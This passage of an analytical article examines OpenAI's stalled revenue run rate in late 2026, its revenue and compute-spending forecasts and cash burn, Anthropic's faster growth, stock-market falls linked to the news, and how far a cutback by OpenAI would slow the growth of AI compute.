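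OpenAI replied that it was "rapidly growing" and becoming more diversified, and said its business run rate had doubled in the third quarter. That quarter ended before the stall began, so the reply does not contradict the Journal's report. OpenAI declined to explain how it calculates its run rate. A company can calculate a run rate from the revenue of a quarter, a month or even a single day, and an unusually good September would make the following two months look worse than they were.

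Two flat months are not much evidence about 2028, because the second quarter was also weak and the year's strongest growth followed it. They are a bigger problem for OpenAI's 2027 forecast.

### The growth OpenAI still needs

On 1 December The Information reported that OpenAI expected revenue of about $105 billion in 2027, triple the $35 billion it expected for 2026 (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*). These figures must refer to booked revenue. The first three quarters of 2026 brought in about $22.5 billion, and a fourth quarter at an annualized run rate of $50 billion would add $12.5 billion, for a total of $35 billion. A forecast for the run rate would have started from $50 billion.

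| Date of forecast | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | $30 billion | $60 billion | about $100 billion | about $200 billion |
| February 2026 | $30 billion | $62 billion | – | over $280 billion |
| July 2026 | $36 billion | – | – | $350 billion |
| December 2026 | $35 billion | $105 billion | – | – |

OpenAI is therefore ahead of the forecast Burnham examined, even after the stall. Its revenue is set to grow 2.7× in 2026, compared with the 2.3× the forecast required. To get from $35 billion in 2026 to $100 billion in 2028, revenue would have to grow about 1.7× a year, down from almost 2× when Burnham wrote. That is still faster than Tesla or Meta averaged, but Nvidia grew faster from a larger base, going from $61 billion to about $215 billion in two years.

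The calculation can also start from the run rate. If R is the run rate at the beginning of 2027 and it grows smoothly by a factor of g each year, then booked revenue will be:

2027 revenue = R × (g − 1) / ln(g)

2028 revenue = R × g × (g − 1) / ln(g)

If R is $50 billion, g must be about 1.6 for revenue to reach $100 billion in 2028. The run rate would then be about $79 billion at the end of 2027 and $125 billion at the end of 2028.

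The new forecast of $105 billion for 2027 is far more demanding. From $50 billion, the run rate would have to grow 3.8× during the year, to about $190 billion. If OpenAI had met its year-end target of $70 billion, 2.1× growth would have been enough. OpenAI's September 2025 forecast showed growth slowing every year, but the new one shows it speeding up, from 2.7× in 2026 to 3× in 2027. Nvidia grew 2.3× in its fastest year from a similar size.

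### Anthropic and the combined trend

OpenAI's sales alone cannot show whether demand for AI is slowing, because customers can move to a rival. For this reason, You and Bye added OpenAI's run rate to Anthropic's in August 2026. They found the total had risen from $30 billion at the start of the year to $105 billion in under eight months, a pace of 7.5× a year, up from 3.1× in 2024 and 4.7× in 2025. The sum mixes OpenAI's net figures with Anthropic's gross ones, which affects its size more than its growth.

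You and Bye offer two readings. The first is that the surge is temporary. Coding agents became good enough for wide use around the time Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in late 2025, and sales growth may slow once most of the people who want such agents have them. OpenAI's growth slowed in the same way after the burst that followed ChatGPT's release. The second is that AI will keep passing such thresholds, such as handling large projects or office work beyond coding, and that each will bring in new customers and spending.

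The main question is whether revenue is growing because existing models are spreading to more users, which slows within a few years, or because models are improving, which could continue for longer. In August, You and Bye already saw a possible slowdown. The combined run rate had nearly doubled in the first quarter, to about $55 billion, but then took around four months to double again. They warned against reading much into this because the dates and amounts were uncertain. OpenAI's flat autumn revenue is some evidence that the surge was temporary, but only weak evidence if customers were leaving for Anthropic.

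You and Bye found the strong growth in 2025 surprising and the acceleration in 2026 "simply astonishing". OpenAI is set to beat the revenue forecast it made in 2025, but it fell far behind its October run-rate target.

Anthropic grew much faster than OpenAI. Its run rate rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025, passed $47 billion by May 2026, and reportedly reached $65 billion by the end of July. Even with no growth after July, Anthropic would book roughly $45 billion in revenue in 2026. To pass $100 billion in revenue in 2027, its run rate that year would have to average about 1.5 times the July level.

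Anthropic's revenue would then have grown from less than $10 billion in 2025 to more than $100 billion in two years, and Anthropic, rather than OpenAI, could be the first to set the precedent that Burnham failed to find. Because Anthropic books cloud sales gross, it would pass $100 billion sooner than under OpenAI's accounting.

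## What the forecast means for compute spending and AI investment

OpenAI had just made deals with the chip companies Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom that implied about $1.3 trillion of spending within a decade. Burnham presumed that OpenAI would pay part of this from its revenue, or from debt raised against that revenue. If revenue fell far short of the forecast, the company would therefore have to scale back.

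Other companies and investors that had bet on OpenAI's value would lose too. Burnham cited the economics writer Noah Smith, who argued that a bet made with borrowed money fails if the value arrives too late. Suppose a company borrows $10 billion for a data centre at 8% interest and must repay the loan after five years. If the data centre earns $3 billion a year from the start, it brings in $15 billion by then, enough to cover the $14 billion owed. If the customers arrive three years late, it brings in only $6 billion and the company defaults, even if the data centre does well afterwards.

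Burnham cautioned that outsiders don't know how large a revenue shortfall OpenAI's financing could withstand. If the plan works with $60 billion in 2028 revenue, it could survive a large shortfall, but even a small one would break it if it needs the full $100 billion.

### The size of the compute bill

The three chip deals covered 26 gigawatts of data-centre capacity, measured by the electricity it can draw: 10 gigawatts each from Nvidia and Broadcom and 6 from AMD. Burnham's total is therefore about $50 billion per gigawatt. Not all the deals were firm orders, and Nvidia's began as a letter of intent. Later totals differ widely, partly because they cover different periods.

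| Date | Amount | What it covers | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $1.3 trillion | Three chip deals, within a decade | about $130 billion |
| Late 2025 | $1.4 trillion | Commitments over eight years, according to Altman | $175 billion |
| February 2026 | about $600 billion | Target for compute spending by 2030 | about $120 billion |
| July 2026 | $856 billion | Forecast for compute and infrastructure, 2026–2030 | $171 billion |
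| December 2026 | about $750 billion | Commitments | – |

CNBC reported the February target, and the Financial Times reported the July forecast in September. Stan warns that part of the difference may come from what each figure counts, since only the July figure explicitly includes infrastructure.

The $1.4 trillion and $856 billion totals have almost the same yearly average, so the drop from the first to the second is not a large retreat. The February target, however, was a real reduction. OpenAI made it while revenue was on course, so its plans can shrink even without a revenue miss. The December figure cannot show whether OpenAI cut back again, because it covers commitments, while the July figure was a spending forecast, which can include purchases that OpenAI has not yet agreed to make.

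Most of OpenAI's compute spending is still to come. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). For total spending to reach $856 billion by the end of 2030, annual spending would then have to grow about 1.65× a year, to roughly $365 billion in 2030. That is slightly more than the $350 billion in revenue OpenAI expects that year.

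### Losses, cash and the room for a miss

OpenAI's July forecasts support Burnham's presumption that the company needs both revenue and outside money. OpenAI expected revenue of about $840 billion from 2026 through 2030, slightly less than it expected to spend on compute and infrastructure alone. It forecast cash burn of $278 billion over the same period, down from about $305 billion in the May forecast. Burn could fall while compute spending rose because partners finance much of the construction, as Stan points out. This moves some of the risk to those partners.

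By the same numbers, if revenue came in 20% below forecast and spending stayed the same, OpenAI would be short roughly another $168 billion, and its cash burn would rise by about 60%. The real increase would be smaller, because serving fewer customers costs less. But OpenAI's planned spending exceeds its forecast revenue by so much that it would have to raise a lot more money to cover even a moderate shortfall.

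OpenAI's costs rose with its sales in the third quarter of 2026. Its adjusted operating loss, which leaves out some items, was $10.9 billion that quarter, according to documents seen by the Wall Street Journal and summarised in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026). The loss was up from $10.1 billion in the second quarter, but it fell from 150% to 109% of revenue. Revenue rose by about $3.3 billion and costs by about $4.1 billion.

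By December, OpenAI expected to burn $45 billion in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). The 2026 figure is roughly 80% above an earlier forecast, which implies that the earlier forecast was about $25 billion. Weak sales explain little of the increase, since revenue for the year is likely to be only about $1 billion below July's forecast. OpenAI's spending accelerated in the second half of the year.

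OpenAI said it held $130 billion. If all of that is available to spend, it covers the expected burn in 2027 more than three times over. July's five-year total leaves about $193 billion of burn for 2028 through 2030, an average of $64 billion a year. If OpenAI started 2027 with $130 billion and raised no more, it would run out of money during 2029.

The company also reportedly cut its latest fundraising target from $30 billion to $20 billion. The $10 billion difference would cover about two months of cash burn at the later rate, so the cut matters little to OpenAI's finances. It would be more worrying if it meant investors were less willing to pay, but a company can also lower its target because it needs less money or considers the price too low.

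So far, OpenAI's behavior has not fit Burnham's argument. Its run rate fell well short of the target for late 2026, but its spending rose. This is weak evidence against his argument, because the shortfall is only two months old and OpenAI has a large reserve. Burnham had in mind a miss against the 2028 forecast, and much of that reserve may be gone by then.

### Does revenue follow compute?

Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, reverses the cause and effect in Burnham's argument. She says that having more compute brings OpenAI more revenue. Altman had made a similar point in the podcast interview that Fortune (2025) covered.

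OpenAI's own record fits this claim well.

| End of year | Data-centre capacity | Run rate | Run rate per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 gigawatts | $2 billion | $10 billion |
| 2024 | 0.6 gigawatts | $5–5.5 billion | $8–9 billion |
| 2025 | 1.9 gigawatts | $21.4 billion | $11 billion |

But the table would look the same if demand drove compute spending, because a company that expects three times as many customers orders three times as much compute.

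Prices and timing can help distinguish the two explanations. If a shortage of compute limits sales, customers have to wait, prices hold or rise, and revenue jumps when a new data centre opens. If the limit is a shortage of customers, sellers cut prices, chips stand idle, and new capacity adds little revenue.

In the spring of 2026, the evidence supported Friar's view. Epoch AI reported that compute was in short supply and that the hourly price of AI chips had risen about 30% that year, and it named OpenAI and Anthropic as the most likely causes. Yet Anthropic's run rate more than tripled in the first quarter, from $9 billion to $30 billion, while its compute spending reportedly doubled only in the following quarter, from about $3 billion to $6 billion. Anthropic's demand appears to have grown before its compute did. The company may have met that demand by moving chips from research to customers,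 which a company can do only for a limited time.

By autumn, the evidence at OpenAI pointed more toward weak demand. Its run rate stalled in October and November, during a half-year when its spending accelerated sharply. It had also been cutting prices aggressively, and The Information reported unsold Nvidia servers and falling rental rates. This evidence isn't conclusive, because OpenAI may have been paying for capacity that was not yet running.

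Outside forecasters expected OpenAI to have 5 to 6 gigawatts of computing capacity by the end of 2026. At that capacity, a revenue run rate of $50 billion would be $8 billion to $10 billion per gigawatt, which is within the range of earlier years. A year in which capacity doubled but revenue didn't would be a much clearer test of the link between the two.

How much a revenue miss would hurt OpenAI depends partly on whether compute or demand limits its sales. If Friar is right that compute is the limit, cutting it after a weak year would also reduce the next year's sales and deepen the shortfall. If demand is the limit, OpenAI could cut unused capacity and lose little revenue.

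### The market falls of October and December

Two days in late 2026 provide a partial test of Burnham's claim that a miss would hurt other companies. On 8 October, the Financial Times published the $50 billion run rate, and on 4 December, markets reacted to the Wall Street Journal's report of the stall.

| | 8 October | 4 December |
|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | −8% | −12% (an hour before the close) |
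| Oracle | −5.5% | lowest price in over three years |
| Intel | −5.3% | – |
| Micron | −4.8% | −4.5% |
| Broadcom | −4.3% | −7.8% |
| AMD | −3.9% | −8.0% |
| Nvidia | −2.9% | −7.8% |
| SoftBank (Tokyo) | – | −7% |
| Nasdaq index | −1.3% | −2.4% |
| S&P 500 index | −0.5% | −1.5% |

On 8 October Brent crude oil rose 4.1% on fears about the war with Iran. Long-term interest rates fell during the day, and two out of three companies in the S&P 500 gained, according to Associated Press' *Rising oil prices, falling technology stocks and reversing bond yields* (2026). A general shock from oil or interest rates therefore does not explain why technology shares did so badly. Wheatley's *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower* (2026) describes how the market opened lower and its losses grew after the Financial Times story.

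CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, and Oracle, which has large contracts with OpenAI, both fell much further than Nvidia, roughly as one would expect if investors were worried about OpenAI's ability to pay. Still, the day was not exceptional. Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Sinks 345 Points as OpenAI Revenue Woes Weigh on Tech Stocks* notes that the Nasdaq and S&P 500 stayed near the record highs they had set that week. The Nasdaq lost 1.9% on 14 October, when a report showed faster inflation, according to ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday 10/14/2026* (2026). It lost 2.6% on 22 October, when AI shares again led the fall.

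The falls on 4 December were larger but have more possible causes. The day before, senators had pressed Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chips that ended up in China. The news site Semafor then reported that Nvidia would probably file its quarterly accounts late, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). A jobs report also showed an unexpected loss of 6,000 jobs. Investors were already nervous about the cost of AI and the borrowing behind it, and in late November the S&P 500 and Nasdaq were heading for their worst November since 2008, according to Reuters' *Wall Street ends higher as battered AI stocks gain in volatile week* (2026).

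Nvidia's own fall is therefore poor evidence about OpenAI. AMD and Broadcom fell just as far without Nvidia's legal and accounting troubles, although investors may have feared tighter export rules for all chipmakers. More S&P 500 companies rose than fell, so the jobs report did not lower the whole market either.

Shares of SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI, give the cleanest evidence because trading in Tokyo ended hours before the US jobs report came out. They rose 15% and then closed down 7%, a fall of about 19% from the day's high. Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026) attributes the reversal partly to the Journal's report.

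The two days are good evidence that investors treat OpenAI's revenue as news about the whole AI industry. They are much weaker evidence that a revenue shortfall would reduce investment in AI. A lower share price makes new money more expensive to raise, but this takes months to affect construction and does not cancel existing chip orders.

### How much a cutback would slow AI development

Epoch AI tentatively estimates that OpenAI used about 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. It converted OpenAI's data-centre capacity into the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s, an Nvidia chip used as a common unit. Chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s had been sold by the end of that year, but chips take time to install. Epoch estimates that the equivalent of about 16 million were in operation if installation takes three months, or 12 million if it takes six, which would make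 OpenAI's share 11% or 14%. Including the compute behind Microsoft's own sales of OpenAI's models would raise OpenAI's total by about a quarter.

To estimate how much a cutback by OpenAI would slow the growth of the world's AI compute, suppose the world has 100 units and OpenAI uses 12.5 of them. Over a year, the world's total triples and OpenAI's quadruples, as they roughly did in 2025, so OpenAI accounts for 37.5 of the 200 new units. If OpenAI halved its expansion and nobody else bought the chips, the world would end the year with about 281 units instead of 300. At the normal rate of growth, it would reach 300 about three weeks late. If OpenAI stopped expanding altogether, the delay would be about six weeks.

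The effect on the most advanced models could be larger. Epoch estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs of Google and Meta used 35% to 45% of the world's AI compute, so OpenAI had nearly a third of the five labs' total. Much of the world's remaining AI compute goes to other work, such as choosing which posts and ads people see.

A loss of confidence across the industry would slow the growth of compute far more than a cutback by OpenAI alone. If the world's compute doubled in a year instead of tripling, it would end the year more than four months behind. Large technology companies' profits from other businesses make such a slowdown less likely, but by May 2026 their investment was using up most of those profits, which left them less able to keep building if investors lost confidence in AI.

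Rivals could take over at least some of the compute that OpenAI gave up. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre that xAI had built for itself, and part of another. Anthropic has also overtaken OpenAI in revenue and earned an adjusted operating margin of 15% in the third quarter, so it can afford more capacity.

Replacing OpenAI as a customer was easier in the spring, when compute was scarce, than in December, when some servers had no buyer. The difficulty also depends on the equipment, because another company can easily use Nvidia's chips, but Broadcom's deal was for chips that OpenAI designed for its own models. A new tenant might also pay less than OpenAI had promised. In that case, the data centres' owners could fail to repay their loans even if the data centres stayed busy and AI development continued almost as before.
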